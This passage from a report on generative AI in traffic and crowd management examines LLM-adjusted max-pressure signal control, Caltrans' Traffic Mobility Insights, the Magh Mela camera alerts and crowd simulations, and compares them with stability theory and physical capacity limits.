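Wei and colleagues also applied this to a predictive controller. It predicts how traffic would develop under different signal timings, picks the timings with the lowest total penalty, carries out the first step, then recalculates. This controller also relies on an assumed saturation flow for each lane, which the language model corrects.

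### Why a half-right weight fails

Suppose 30 cars are waiting on a blocked road and 12 on an open one. The roads beyond are empty, and both approaches normally discharge at the same rate. Max pressure then compares 30 times the blocked road's weight with 12.

| Weight of the blocked road | Its pressure | Pressure of the open road | Green goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 12 | Blocked road |
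| 0.7 | 21 | 12 | Blocked road |
| 0.5 | 15 | 12 | Blocked road |
| 0.3 | 9 | 12 | Open road |
| 0 | 0 | 12 | Open road |

The tipping point is 12/30, or 0.4, but it changes with the queues. If the blocked queue grows to 60 while the open one shrinks to 6, the tipping point drops to 0.1. A weight of 0.3 then fails too, because 0.3 × 60 is 18, which is more than 6. Only a weight close to zero reliably prevents the blocked road from getting a green light, and every wrong choice wastes at least 15 seconds.

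A weight of 0.5 would be reasonable if the crash had closed one of two lanes. In an example from Wei and colleagues, roadworks closed a lane completely, but the model still gave it 0.5 when it had no retrieved cases. It gave 0.7 with a shorter prompt that left out the step-by-step instructions. When the system retrieved two past cases that both set the closed lane to zero, the model did the same.

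Setting a road's weight to zero can leave it without a green light after it reopens. In the published algorithm, weights carry over from one step to the next until the language model revises them. If the crash report is still active after the road reopens, the road still has zero pressure and gets no green while traffic on other phases has positive pressure. The 45-second limit ends the current green but does not give the next one to the reopened road. Either an expiry time for changed weights or a limit on how long any approach can stay red would prevent this, but the published algorithm includes neither.

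### Results at one simulated intersection

Wei and colleagues tested the design in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, at one isolated intersection during a 60-minute morning peak. They set moderate demand at 60 per cent of heavy demand. The database began with three crash cases and three roadworks cases. The language models were DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which their developers have since replaced.

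The table gives average delay in seconds. With retrieval, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o produced identical results.

| Controller and demand | Incident | Controller alone | With GPT-4o, no retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pressure, heavy | Crash | 305.51 | 262.81 | 232.33 |
| Max pressure, heavy | Roadworks | 140.19 | 139.44 | 134.67 |
| Max pressure, moderate | Crash | 213.43 | 191.92 | 177.88 |
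| Max pressure, moderate | Roadworks | 28.54 | 27.48 | 25.90 |
| Predictive, heavy | Crash | 215.88 | 190.15 | 185.28 |
| Predictive, heavy | Roadworks | 135.88 | 136.93 | 121.62 |
| Predictive, moderate | Crash | 197.56 | 186.38 | 166.22 |
| Predictive, moderate | Roadworks | 54.84 | 59.75 | 49.49 |

Retrieval cut delay in all eight tests, by between 4 and 24 per cent. Without it, GPT-4o increased delay in two of them, by up to 9 per cent for roadworks in moderate traffic under the predictive controller. So a bad adjustment can increase delay even when a conventional controller makes every switching decision.

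The choice of controller sometimes mattered more than the language model. For roadworks in moderate traffic, max pressure alone had an average delay of 28.54 seconds, while the predictive controller with the full system added had 49.49 seconds. After a crash in heavy traffic, the predictive controller alone beat max pressure with the full system. A city could gain as much from first comparing ordinary controllers as from adding a language model.

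Many of the published figures are identical to two decimal places. After the crash in heavy traffic, both language models gave 262.81 seconds under max pressure, with and without the step-by-step instructions. The models presumably chose the same weights, and the simulator replayed the same hour of traffic. Wei and colleagues report no variation between runs for these tests, so a difference of one or two seconds may mean very little.

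The tests lack a comparison with a simple lookup table, which would be the most useful one to add. The incident description already separates time, place and type, and the retrieved cases nearly give away the answer. A few lines of code could set the weight of every closed lane to zero and would probably do about as well. Two different models gave identical results with retrieval, which also suggests that a table would be enough. For crashes and roadworks, these tests support correcting the weights, but they don't show that the correction needs a language model. The case for using one has to rest on incidents that nobody anticipated when writing the table.

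### Incidents missing from the database

Two of the tests by Wei and colleagues address this. One involved ambulances that needed priority, and the other involved elderly pedestrians who walked at 0.7 metres per second. The database held no relevant case for either. The system responded to each incident twice, and the second time it could retrieve its first attempt and the checker's comments.

These are the results in heavy traffic, with DeepSeek-V3 first and GPT-4o second in each pair.

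| Test | Controller alone | Short prompt only | First encounter | Second encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly crossings completed, max pressure | 29.73% | 4.05% / 16.22% | 84.46% / 97.97% | 98.65% / 98.65% |
| Elderly crossings completed, predictive | 18.92% | 22.97% / 27.70% | 39.86% / 86.49% | 82.88% / 96.62% |
| Ambulance delay, max pressure | 97.6 s | 65.1 s / 71.5 s | 5.2 s / 71.0 s | 0 s / 6.3 s |
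| Ambulance delay, predictive | 50.4 s | 65.7 s / 47.1 s | 4.2 s / 28.0 s | 1.9 s / 5.4 s |

The best evidence for this design is that it greatly improved on the controller alone without anyone writing a rule for elderly pedestrians. But performance on the first encounter was unpredictable. DeepSeek-V3 cleared the way for ambulances almost at once but did much worse than GPT-4o on the crossings.

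The percentages also don't show how many people a failure affects. Nearly all the crossing figures fit a total of 148 pedestrians. If that total is right, 23 people had not finished crossing when the green ended at DeepSeek-V3's first encounter under max pressure, and two had not finished at the second. With the short prompt, only six people made it across, compared with 44 without a language model.

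In a rare emergency, the first encounter may be the only one. The second encounter also repeated the same incident, so it shows that the system can reuse a stored answer but gives little evidence of how it would handle a similar incident with different details. A city could rehearse hundreds of incidents in a simulator before launch and have engineers review the stored cases. This seems a sensible way to use the design, but it moves much of the work back to the engineers, and the system would still meet any unrehearsed incident for the first time.

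The baselines were also weak. The simulated controller apparently lacked the ambulance-triggered green that some real signals already have. The minimum green for these crossings was 30 seconds, long enough to walk 21 metres at 0.7 metres per second. A longer minimum green on request would guarantee slow walkers a set time, while lane weights can only help them indirectly, by making the controller more likely to keep the parallel traffic moving.

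### What the checker can and cannot catch

The algorithm by Wei and colleagues stores the verdict from the check in step 4 but passes the weights to the controller even when the check rejects them. This conflicts with the caption to one of their diagrams, which describes verified outputs going to the controller. The check can therefore improve the response to the next incident of the same kind, but the controller still handles the current one with the faulty weights.

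The checker is also a language model, so it may make the same mistakes as the first model. A separate prompt and settings that make its answers more consistent help somewhat. But one of its checks compares the lanes that changed with the lanes the incident affected, and a language model also infers which lanes were affected. If both calls misidentify the blocked approach, the wrong answer passes the check.

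*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 42 groups of studies, warns against this kind of arrangement. It says that a model should not verify a safety-critical action using only the reasoning that produced it, and that a separate monitor should be able to reject the action and switch to a tested fallback. It also warns that stored memory can go stale or carry errors from one episode into another. In the virtual police system, an error that the checker approves becomes a precedent, and the model may copy it in later incidents.

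All of this assumes a correct incident description. Wei and colleagues expect it to come from cameras with image-reading models, or from drivers who report incidents through a mapping app. Either source can be late or wrong. If a report gives the wrong approach, the open road loses its green time while the blocked one keeps it.

### Other layered designs

A rule-based filter can do part of the checker's job more reliably. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) combines a forecasting model, a controller that proposes an action from the forecast, and a language model that accepts or changes the proposal. Ordinary code then enforces the limits on green and yellow times and protects pedestrian requests. For example, if the north–south green has already lasted 25 seconds and the maximum is 45, the code cuts a request for 30 more seconds to 20.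 The system can also replace an unacceptable recommendation with the controller's own choice.

Shi reports no violations in simulation after filtering, as one would expect from code written to prevent them. The filter has no information about whether a road is blocked, so it would allow 20 more seconds of green for stationary traffic. The language model also has more authority here than "decision support" implies, because any recommendation within the limits replaces the controller's choice. In practice, the model is close to choosing the signals itself.

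*SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the virtual police design. A language model turns written emergency instructions into a set of priorities, which is one of several inputs to a reinforcement-learning controller that chooses the signal phase. The paper reports shorter waits than under fixed-time control, actuated control and one other learned controller, in tests on four simulated intersections modelled on Kolkata. It also analyses how performance declines if the language model fails and the system falls back. However, a well-formed priority for the wrong road would be harder to handle than a missing answer, because software can detect a missing answer but the wrong priority would look normal.

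The language model can also supply forecasts. *LIDSA* (2026) describes a system called LLM-AG, in which a central language model predicts incoming traffic for reinforcement-learning controllers at each intersection. *EvoSignal* uses a language model earlier, to help design the controller's program. Engineers could then read and test the program before installing it, which they cannot do with a weight set during an emergency.

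### The missing field trial

No field trial of a design like Virtual Traffic Police appears to have been published. Sabir and colleagues class it as tested only in simulation. Only one of their 42 groups of studies included a controlled test in real traffic, and that test was of a self-driving system. None of the groups gave substantial evidence about robustness and failures. The ratings come from a single author-led process with help from a language model, and no second team coded the studies independently, but the lack of field tests is clear even so.

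They recommend comparing four versions under the same conditions: the conventional controller alone, the language model alone, the two together, and the two together with an independent monitor and fallback. Wei and colleagues tested only the conventional controller alone and the two together, and left a safety filter and tests on whole networks to future work.

Traffic-R1 remains the closest thing to field evidence, though its model writes signal plans and does not correct another controller's settings. Zou and colleagues say the deployment's small scale and restrictions from traffic agencies kept them from analysing instability caused by hallucination in detail. The layered design is supposed to contain that instability. In California, NCST's *Enabling Next-Generation Safe, Efficient and Reliable Traffic Signal Management* describes a plan to test signal control with image-reading language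 models at an instrumented intersection in Riverside, using real-world data and simulation, but gives no results.

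## The case for generative models as advisers to operators and planners

A language model that chooses a signal phase every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day at one intersection, and no city could pay people to check them all. A model that advises operators produces far fewer outputs, and a person reads each one before anything changes on the street. If nobody acts on a suggestion, the signals keep following their existing plan. Errors therefore do less harm. An engineer might need ten minutes on the phone to rule out an invented road closure, whereas a model controlling the signals could start holding back traffic at once.

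Advising also suits language models better than controlling signals. Control room staff and planners spend a lot of time searching separate databases, logs and documents for answers, such as which lanes are closed tonight or what the manual allows. Language models are good at finding and summarising text, whereas max pressure can already pick a signal phase from queue counts with simple arithmetic. Traffic-R1 works mostly as an adviser, and its street trial offers some evidence that it saves staff time.

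### What Traffic Mobility Insights does

Engineers at Caltrans can type a question about California's highways into a tool called Traffic Mobility Insights and get an answer in plain English. Most of the published figures about it come from the California Department of Technology's *From Hours to Minutes* (2026), the state's own nomination of the tool for an award.

The tool brings together seven statewide data systems covering traffic volumes and speeds, crashes, lane closures, weather, highway patrol incidents, roadside equipment and the highway network. It also searches nearly 1,500 policy and operational documents. Previously, to answer a question about one highway corridor, an engineer had to extract data from several systems and reconcile them by hand. This took hours, and the result depended on who knew which system to query. Most answers now arrive in under 45 seconds, with links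 to the data and policy behind them. The department says staff review every output before it informs a decision.

Someone planning night roadworks, for example, might ask a generative model which evenings have the least traffic on a stretch of road, whether another closure is planned nearby, and what hours the rules allow. Without it, they might have to search two databases and a manual.

The tool also predicts where congestion will develop and updates its forecasts every 25 minutes. That is frequent enough for planning around a normal rush hour, but too slow for responding to a crash. If 600 more vehicles an hour arrive at a blockage than can pass it, the queue grows by 250 vehicles between forecasts. At 7 metres per vehicle, they fill two lanes for almost 900 metres. After a crash, staff would have to rely on the live incident data instead.

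### How far staff can check an answer

Links to sources are the tool's main protection against hallucination. An engineer can check a summary of a closure policy in a minute by opening the document and reading the relevant paragraph, but a number computed from the tool's 33 billion mobility records is harder to confirm.

An engineer might ask how much delay a road has in the morning peak. The software must then choose which hours count as the peak, which direction to include, and the speed below which traffic counts as delayed. Two reasonable sets of choices can give very different totals, though both answers would link to the same database. The California Department of Technology writes that the design makes each step visible, which would help if the steps shown include those choices. The linked data would still omit any lane closure that nobody has entered yet.

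The headline saving, "from hours to minutes", covers producing an answer and not checking it. If a corridor analysis took three hours by hand and now takes one minute plus half an hour of checking, the saving is still large. If checking means redoing the calculation, most of it disappears. (A companion tool, Road Safety Insights, drafts safety reports that also need review.)

In slides from October 2025, Caltrans (2025) valued the time saved in its trial of another assistant, Microsoft's Copilot, at $40,740. It assumed that each use saved six minutes of work at $30 an hour, which implies about 13,600 uses. The estimate relies on what staff reported and does not account for whether the answers were right.

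It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the language model. Joining seven data systems would save time even if engineers used ordinary maps, menus and charts. The language model also lets staff ask questions in plain language and search the policy documents, which probably helps new staff most. A fair test would give one group the joined data with a conventional dashboard and another the same data with the language model, but the state has not reported such a comparison.

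### From a one-dollar trial to statewide use

The project grew out of a 2023 order by Governor Gavin Newsom on the use of generative AI in state government. The next year, Caltrans (2024) announced what it called California's first contracts with generative AI vendors. A list from the California Government Operations Agency includes traffic trials by two consulting firms, Accenture and Deloitte.

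Under Caltrans' *Agreement 51B0001* (2024), Accenture could receive at most $1 for its trial. The state provided the test environment, and the California Department of Technology (2024) capped the cost of each environment at $500,000. Accenture's incentive was the chance of a statewide contract, because completing the trial counted towards selection.

In the trial, Accenture had to show that its tool could, among other things, detect incidents, recommend changes to ramp meters (signals that control entry to a highway), suggest evacuation routes and draft incident reports. Caltrans staff were scheduled to start testing a quarter of the required uses within 30 business days of Accenture getting access to the environment, and all of them within 90.

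Accenture also wrote the quality metrics, subject to the state's approval, and the framework for monitoring performance against them. Its plan had to cover risks such as bias and answers that change when a user rephrases the question. The acceptance criteria included encryption, security logging and a working model, but no minimum accuracy. Caltrans kept the sole right to accept or reject the work, so it could have rejected an inaccurate tool, but outsiders cannot tell what standard it applied.

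The contract required a final report with performance metrics, test results and a list of defects found and fixed. That report would be the obvious place to check the state's accuracy claims, but it does not appear to be public.

In April 2025 the state moved the project to its next phase. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies to improve efficiency in state government* (2025), Accenture's tool used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models. The announcement does not name the model.

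California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers on the budget, had just criticised the governor's AI timeline as hasty. Its analyst Brian Metzker told CapRadio that the state did not know the project's full scope and cost (*Newsom announces new AI agreements for government work*, 2025). The office wanted the legislature to require more information about testing and to limit the number of initial projects.

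The California Department of Technology writes that production use began in August 2025 and that Caltrans treated the tool as a production system, not an experiment. But Caltrans still presented it as a proof of concept in October 2025, and the California Transportation Commission (2025) wrote that Caltrans was "piloting" it. In August 2026, the State of California's *Traffic mobility insights project* page still described Caltrans as testing whether generative AI could help. Some of this wording may be outdated, but engineers need to know whether they are using a finished tool or helping to test one, since that affects how carefully they should check its answers.

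Funding has also been uncertain. The governor's revised budget of May 2026 requested $16.4 million for Traffic Mobility Insights and Road Safety Insights, including seven staff positions. In the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), legislative staff recommended rejecting the request "without prejudice", which allows it to be brought back. The agenda lists the item among those decided 3–0. The final budget for 2026–27 gave the two tools $7.2 million for one year, according to the California State Budget's *Transportation* chapter. Neither document explains the cut, so the cut is little evidence of how well the tools work.

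### What 95 per cent accuracy could mean

The California Department of Technology reports 95 per cent accuracy for "station-level delay detection", where a station is presumably a group of detectors at one point on a highway. The award nomination does not explain how accuracy was measured, how large the sample was or what counted as a delay.

Suppose that 100 of 2,000 stations have delayed traffic at some moment. Two very different detectors would both be 95 per cent accurate.

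| Detector | Delayed stations flagged, out of 100 | Clear stations wrongly flagged, out of 1,900 | Correct results, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds most delays, with some false alarms | 95 | 95 | 1,900 (95%) |
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 1,900 (95%) |

Half of the working detector's alerts are false, and a detector that never flags anything scores just as well. Caltrans's detector is surely better than that, but the published figure doesn't show by how much. The share of real delays it found and the share of its alerts that were correct would be far more informative.

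The figure also covers only delay detection, which software can do by classifying sensor data, without a language model. It does not show whether the plain-language answers are right, whether the linked documents support them, or whether the congestion forecasts are accurate. Caltrans could test all of these. It could ask the tool several hundred real questions with known answers, and compare each forecast with the traffic that followed. The nomination contains no such results and cites no outside evaluation.

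Evacuation routes need the most rigorous testing. During wildfires and earthquakes, incident teams used to wait for data from several sources before they could identify safe routes. The tool now generates routes that account for bridge closures and current highway conditions. The nomination does not describe any evacuation in which a team used these routes.

An open route may still have too little capacity. If 9,000 vehicles have to leave on two lanes that each carry 1,800 an hour, evacuation will take two and a half hours. Most of the seven data systems also appear to cover state highways, whereas people usually start an evacuation on local streets. The tool may be most useful well before a fire, when staff can generate routes for likely scenarios, check the capacity of each one and rehearse the good ones. During a fire, they would then choose among plans that people had already reviewed.

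### Green Light's narrower advice

Google's Green Light also advises traffic engineers, but only on signal timing. Google uses driving data from Maps to infer an intersection's current timings, models the traffic passing through, and recommends adjustments such as a different offset between neighbouring signals. A city engineer decides whether to enter the change in the existing controller.

Google describes Green Light as a system that estimates traffic and finds better signal timings. It is not a language model and does not seem to be generative in any other important way, so its results are poor evidence for or against generative advisers.

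Its advice is easier to check than most answers from Traffic Mobility Insights. An engineer can compare the old offset with the new one, confirm that pedestrians still have enough time, and count stops before and after the change. If traffic gets worse, the engineer can restore the old offset. Engineers have no such simple way to check a paragraph about a corridor's problems. When a city needs to set a few numbers, a narrow tool like this is probably the better adviser. The case for a language model is stronger when the question involves rules, written reports or several kinds of data.

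### Alerts at the Magh Mela

Crowd managers have less experience with generative advisers. One of the few live trials took place in January 2026 at the Magh Mela, an annual Hindu pilgrimage in Prayagraj, India. The site and its main entrances had 400 cameras, 197 of them with AI functions. Hindustan Times' *Magh Mela* reported that officials at the company that runs the city's monitoring system began testing a "generative AI" layer on top of these functions.

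Mani Shanker Tripathi, the company's IT manager, said the system has two components. One picks out possible incidents, such as a fight, using criteria set in the software. The other assesses each possible incident and either raises an alert or rejects it. The team is also tuning the system to flag anyone who visits the same place more than six times within 30 minutes. A thief might do this, but so might a food seller, a steward or a parent looking for a lost child.

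Suppose 100 fights break out, and the first component flags 90 of them along with 1,000 harmless scenes. If the second component accepts 90 per cent of the flagged fights and rejects 95 per cent of the harmless scenes, staff receive 131 alerts instead of 1,090, and 81 of the 131 are real. But the system now misses 19 fights instead of 10, because the second component rejects nine real fights and cannot recover the 10 that the first overlooked.

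The newspaper calls the second component a "discriminator", a term from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network creates artificial examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. As Tripathi describes it, the system gives staff camera analytics with an extra filter and creates no new text, images or movements during operation, so "generative" may describe how the developers trained it or may just be a label.

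Officials reported 95 per cent accuracy in tracking, which means following a person or vehicle between video frames so that the software does not count it twice. They gave no accuracy figure for the alerts. The trial involved a real crowd, but the report gives neither the method used to measure tracking accuracy nor the density of the crowd, which greatly affects camera counts. The system is still in testing, and officials plan to improve it at later Magh Melas before the 2031 Kumbh, a much larger pilgrimage.

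### Simulated crowds and evacuations

Planners have more time than control room operators do. They can simulate an event months in advance, discard a strange result and try again.

*Generative AI-Powered Digital Twins for Crowd Management in Large-Scale Events* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a system that combines a digital twin of an event with a language model. Planners describe a scenario in ordinary words, and the software configures and runs a crowd simulation. This lets people who can't program test many more plans. The language model handles the conversation, while the simulation calculates each person's movements separately.

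If the software misunderstands a planner's question, it can give a convincing answer to a different one. For example, a planner might ask what happens when 5,000 people arrive "around six" at a gate that lets 4 people through each second. If the software spreads the arrivals over an hour, about 1.4 people reach the gate each second and no queue forms. If it spreads them over 15 minutes, 1,400 people are still waiting at the end of that period. The preprint describes a step that validates each configuration, but software can only check whether the settings are possible, not whether they match what the planner meant, so the planner needs to see the arrival period before the simulation runs.

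The preprint places its prototype at technology readiness level 4, which normally means validation in a laboratory. Its summary of results covers the simulated crowd's behaviour and the software's reliability but includes no comparison with a real event.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI interactive framework for smart evacuation safety analysis in large infrastructures*, used a generative model to replace most of the simulation. They trained neural networks on the floor plans of 66 real buildings, including airport terminals, stadiums and stations, and on a database of simulated evacuations from them. The networks predict the total evacuation time, the flow through each exit and how crowd density changes across the floor. The design includes a generative adversarial network. Users can then discuss the risks with a separate language model and get suggestions for improvements.

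They report accuracy of over 90 per cent. Because the training evacuations were simulated, this presumably measures agreement with the simulator. Suppose the simulator gives 8 minutes for a building, the network predicts 7.5, and a real crowd would take 11. The network is within about 6 per cent of the simulator but underestimates the real time by almost a third. A designer can use such a tool to compare many layouts quickly, then run a full simulation of the best few. Any judgement that the building is safe still depends on how well the simulator represents people.

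Yang, Zhang and Gu (2026) tried to improve that representation in *Large Language Model–Enhanced Agent-Based Modeling for Intelligent Crowd Evacuation under Disaster Scenarios*. In a conventional simulation, each person follows fixed rules, such as heading for the nearest exit. Yang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person or driver a personality, a view of the surroundings and a record of past decisions, and used a language model to choose each one's next action. The simulated people can also exchange information, so one who hears that an exit is blocked might turn back even though no one wrote a rule for that case.

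They tested the method on a scenario based on a real disaster and reported more flexible and realistic behaviour than under traditional rules. Their conference summary gives no figures and describes no comparison with how people actually moved. A language model can produce plausible behaviour because it has learned from written accounts of disasters, but some of those accounts exaggerate panic, and the model could repeat the mistake. A better test would compare the simulated exit choices and delays before leaving with video of real evacuations.

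Language-model agents may help planners study which exits people choose, and so where a dangerous density might develop. In a crowd crush, however, people no longer control their own movement, so accurate physics matters more to the simulation than realistic personalities.

### When advice becomes control

Operators can reject bad advice only if they have time to check it. If a decision is due in five minutes and checking the answer takes twenty, they have to accept or ignore it without checking it. Crowds can leave even less time. In the earlier example of a narrow gate, density doubled within a minute, so an adviser that took 45 seconds to answer would use up most of that minute before a steward heard anything.

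Operators also need a way to find out what is happening without the model. The California Department of Technology says Traffic Mobility Insights preserves knowledge that used to leave with retiring staff. That is an advantage, but engineers who have only used the tool may not know how to query the original systems. They would struggle to recognise a wrong answer or to keep working during an outage. Caltrans could guard against this by keeping the old systems accessible and having staff answer a sample of questions by hand.

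A draft warning on a dispatcher's screen is advice. If software sends the same text straight to roadside signs or phones, nobody reviews it first and the software is directing traffic, even though no traffic signal has changed. A correction may arrive after drivers have already turned off. The 2024 contract with Accenture listed connecting generative AI "with emergency responses" among the uses to test, but did not specify whether a person would approve each message.

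A practical way to classify such a system is by what happens when the operator does nothing. The system is still an adviser if the message waits for approval, but if the message goes out after 30 seconds unless someone cancels it, the system has control and the operator has a veto.

Agencies may also extend an adviser's role over time. In its October 2025 slides, Caltrans listed "Dynamic Signal Phasing for High-Volume Traffic" among future uses of AI. That single line does not amount to a plan, and the slides do not specify a generative model. A good record in answering engineers' questions would be little evidence that a language model could run signals, because it would have to make decisions every few seconds without review.

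Software can also take decisions away from staff by filtering what they see. At the Magh Mela, the second component rejects possible incidents before an alert goes out. Officers can therefore dismiss false alerts but not question wrong rejections, which they never see. Sending staff a random sample of the rejected scenes would let them estimate how many real incidents the component rejects.

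## The case for simple rules, physical capacity and trained staff

A language model may pick a better signal phase or answer a planner's question faster, but it cannot make an intersection or a lane carry more than its physical limit. Sceptics argue from this limit that the worst congestion and crowding come mostly from too little room, poor preparation, or staff who lack the authority to close a gate. On this view, models may still help with the smaller part of the problem, but engineers can verify a simple rule more easily than a learned one.

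### What the stability theorem guarantees

The strongest argument for max pressure is Varaiya's 2013 proof that it keeps a road network stable at every level of demand that some signal plan could handle, short of the exact limit. A network is stable if the number of waiting vehicles, averaged over a long time, stays below some fixed number.

*Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing* (Levin, 2023) illustrates that limit with two conflicting movements, each able to discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour. If 900 vehicles an hour arrive for one and 700 for the other, the first needs green at least 50 per cent of the time and the second at least 39 per cent, so a workable split exists (ignoring the time lost in changeovers). Max pressure will keep both queues bounded without requiring the arrival rates as an input. A fixed-time plan could do so only if the engineer knew those rates.

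If 1,000 and 900 vehicles arrive instead, the two movements need 56 and 50 per cent of the time, or 106 per cent in total. The queues then grow by at least 100 vehicles an hour, whether max pressure, a language model or a police officer runs the signal.

For a whole network, the condition is that some achievable mix of phases satisfies the following for every movement from road $l$ to road $m$:

$$f_l\, r_{lm} < c_{lm}\, g_{lm}$$

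Here $f_l$ is the average flow on road $l$ and $g_{lm}$ is the share of time the movement has a green light. As in the formula for pressure, $r_{lm}$ is a turning share and $c_{lm}$ is a saturation flow.

The proof follows the sum of the squared queues, in which long queues count for more. Moving one car from a queue of 20 into a queue of 18 lowers that sum from 724 to 722. Moving one from a queue of 10 into a queue of 2 lowers it from 104 to 90. The gap between the two queues determines the size of the drop, and pressure is a total of such gaps, weighted by how fast vehicles can move. A controller that always serves the largest pressure therefore pushes the sum down about as fast as any controller can. Al Asif and colleagues give the resulting inequality for demand within capacity:

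$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|X(t+1)|^2-|X(t)|^2 \;\middle|\; X(t)\right] \le k-\varepsilon\,|X(t)|$$

$|X(t)|^2$ is the sum of squared queues at time $t$, $|X(t)|$ is the total queue, and $k$ and $\varepsilon$ are positive constants. When the total queue exceeds $k/\varepsilon$, the expected change in the sum of squares is negative, so the queues tend to shrink. The long-run average of the total queue cannot exceed $k/\varepsilon$.

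The constant $\varepsilon$ reflects spare capacity. If $k$ is 600 and $\varepsilon$ is 2, the bound is 300 vehicles. If demand rises until $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the bound becomes 1,200. A network can be stable in this sense while drivers wait a very long time, and stability does not guarantee the shortest delay. Levin's table of 17 simulation studies lists some improvement under max pressure in 14 and none in three. About half of the 17 compared it only with fixed-time signals.

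### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that demand is within capacity, that queues never run out of room, and that the controller has the right average saturation flows and turning shares. Real roads have limited room for queues, and under that limit it is easy to construct a gridlock that no controller can clear, as Varaiya himself pointed out.

Later work has relaxed this assumption. According to Al Asif and colleagues, Li and Jabari proved stability in 2019 for a version of max pressure that gives more weight to vehicles near the intersection and accounts for the limited space on roads inside the network. Their model still allows unlimited queues on the roads leading in, so it doesn't show where those vehicles would wait. Levin also warns that nobody has proved stability for the most realistic models of how drivers follow one another, so it is unclear whether the theorem applies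 to actual traffic.

The guarantee is therefore weaker in practice than in theory, and a learned controller usually has no comparable guarantee even in theory. Many reinforcement-learning controllers use pressure in their reward, but Al Asif and colleagues point out that this does not make the theorem apply to them, because nothing forces the trained controller to choose the phase with the largest pressure.

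Testing cannot easily substitute for a proof. An intersection with eight queues of 0 to 40 vehicles has about 8 trillion possible combinations of queue lengths, before counting incidents or anything written in a prompt. A test of a million situations would cover about one in 8 million of them. With max pressure, an engineer can check any single decision with a calculator, and the proof covers every combination as long as its assumptions hold.

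One exception, cited by Al Asif and colleagues, is a 2026 method by Zhu and Tan that uses learning to adjust how several kinds of pressure combine but keeps the max-pressure structure and its guarantees. For future research, Al Asif and colleagues also suggest letting a learned controller choose freely within mathematical limits that preserve stability. Cities may eventually be able to combine learning with a guarantee, but the published language model controllers don't yet do so.

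Max pressure has been tested on real streets only slightly more than language models have. Al Asif and colleagues describe three trials. At one intersection in Jerusalem, travel times were about 4 per cent shorter than under the earlier fixed-time plan. At seven intersections in India and Indonesia, delay fell by 12 to 30 per cent on the approach that improved most at each intersection. At a T-junction in Nesher, Israel, queues were shorter than under actuated control. All three controllers used travel times or delays instead of queue counts, and the one in India and Indonesia did not account for the roads beyond the intersection. None of the trials therefore tested the rule that Varaiya analysed.

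*Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024), from the state's transport department, describes a test with a real signal controller connected to simulated traffic. At that point, nobody had tried max pressure on actual signals in the United States. According to Minnesota Transportation Research's *refining max pressure traffic signal control to improve traffic flow* (2025), the next phase would begin with one live signal in Hennepin County and then move to a corridor of three to five. Before the live trial, engineers would check that the system handles pedestrian calls, emergency vehicles and flashing red.

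### More capacity and the drivers it attracts

When demand exceeds capacity, a city has to add capacity, hold vehicles back or reduce the number of trips. In the example with 1,000 and 900 arrivals, a second lane on the first approach would double its saturation flow to 3,600. That movement would then need green for 28 per cent of the time instead of 56, and the two movements together would need 78 per cent. On the old layout they needed 106 per cent, which no signal controller could provide.

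But when driving gets easier, people may drive more, which transport researchers call induced traffic. Some drivers may return to a road they used to avoid at rush hour, and other people may switch from the bus or make trips they previously skipped. Suppose 1,850 vehicles an hour arrive at a road that can carry only 1,800, so a queue builds. Better signal timing raises the capacity to 1,900, and the queue shrinks. If the shorter wait attracts another 60 vehicles an hour, 1,910 arrive and the queue starts growing again.

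The familiar evidence for induced traffic comes from new and widened roads, and it may not carry over to signal timing. A signal change that saves a few seconds gives people much less reason to change their habits than a new highway does. The closest evidence in Levin's review is a 2019 simulation by Sha and Chow. When drivers kept to fixed routes, a centralised controller had lower delays than max pressure, but when drivers could change routes, the two performed about the same. Rerouting can evidently cancel one controller's advantage over another, but the simulation does not show whether people make extra trips.

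Induced traffic is therefore a weak objection to better signals, and it applies equally to max pressure and a language model. It is a stronger objection to adding lanes instead. The extra trips also have some value to the people who make them, so money spent on a road that fills up again is not necessarily wasted.

### How walkable width limits a crowd

The case for physical capacity is stronger for crowds, because people can die when space runs out. In Hindustan Times' *A fine balance*, Monika Vij, a geographer at Miranda House in Delhi who maps pressure points at pilgrimage sites, says planners often get the first calculation wrong by using the width of the lane instead of the width people can walk through. Parked vehicles, food stalls, hawkers and festival structures take up space. Some lanes are so narrow that people enter and leave by the same opening and meet head-on.

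Suppose each metre of walkable width lets 82 people through a minute, or just under 1.4 a second, which is slower than the free-flowing lane in the earlier example. If 250 people arrive each minute, those who cannot get through wait in an area of 200 square metres. An extra 800 people there raise the density by 4 people per square metre.

| Walkable width | People through per minute | People left over per minute | Time until density rises by 4 per square metre |
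|---|---|---|---|
| 3 metres (the full lane) | 246 | 4 | 200 minutes |
| 2 metres (stalls take up a metre) | 164 | 86 | About 9 minutes |
| 1 metre (people leaving take up another) | 82 | 168 | About 5 minutes |

A planner using the full width would expect the crowd to build up gradually over more than three hours, perhaps longer than the evening rush. If stalls block a metre of that width, the waiting area becomes dangerous in nine minutes. The real time could be even shorter, because the flow can fall as the crowd gets denser.

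Better software does not correct this mistake by itself, because a simulation that uses the full width of the lane will also predict a safe evening. Someone with a tape measure can find the missing metre, and the organisers can then move the stalls or admit fewer people.

O. P. Singh, a former police chief of the Indian state of Haryana, proposes an equally simple rule in the same article. If the exits can clear 20,000 people an hour, organisers should not let in 60,000. At the rate assumed here, clearing 20,000 people an hour takes about 4 metres of walkable exit width.

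Limiting entry also requires space for the people who have to wait. If the 2-metre lane admits 164 people a minute, another 86 a minute have to wait outside, which adds up to 5,160 people over an hour. At 2 people per square metre, they need almost 2,600 square metres, roughly a third of a football pitch. An organiser without that space has to spread the arrivals over more hours or make the event smaller.

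### Crowd science and policing

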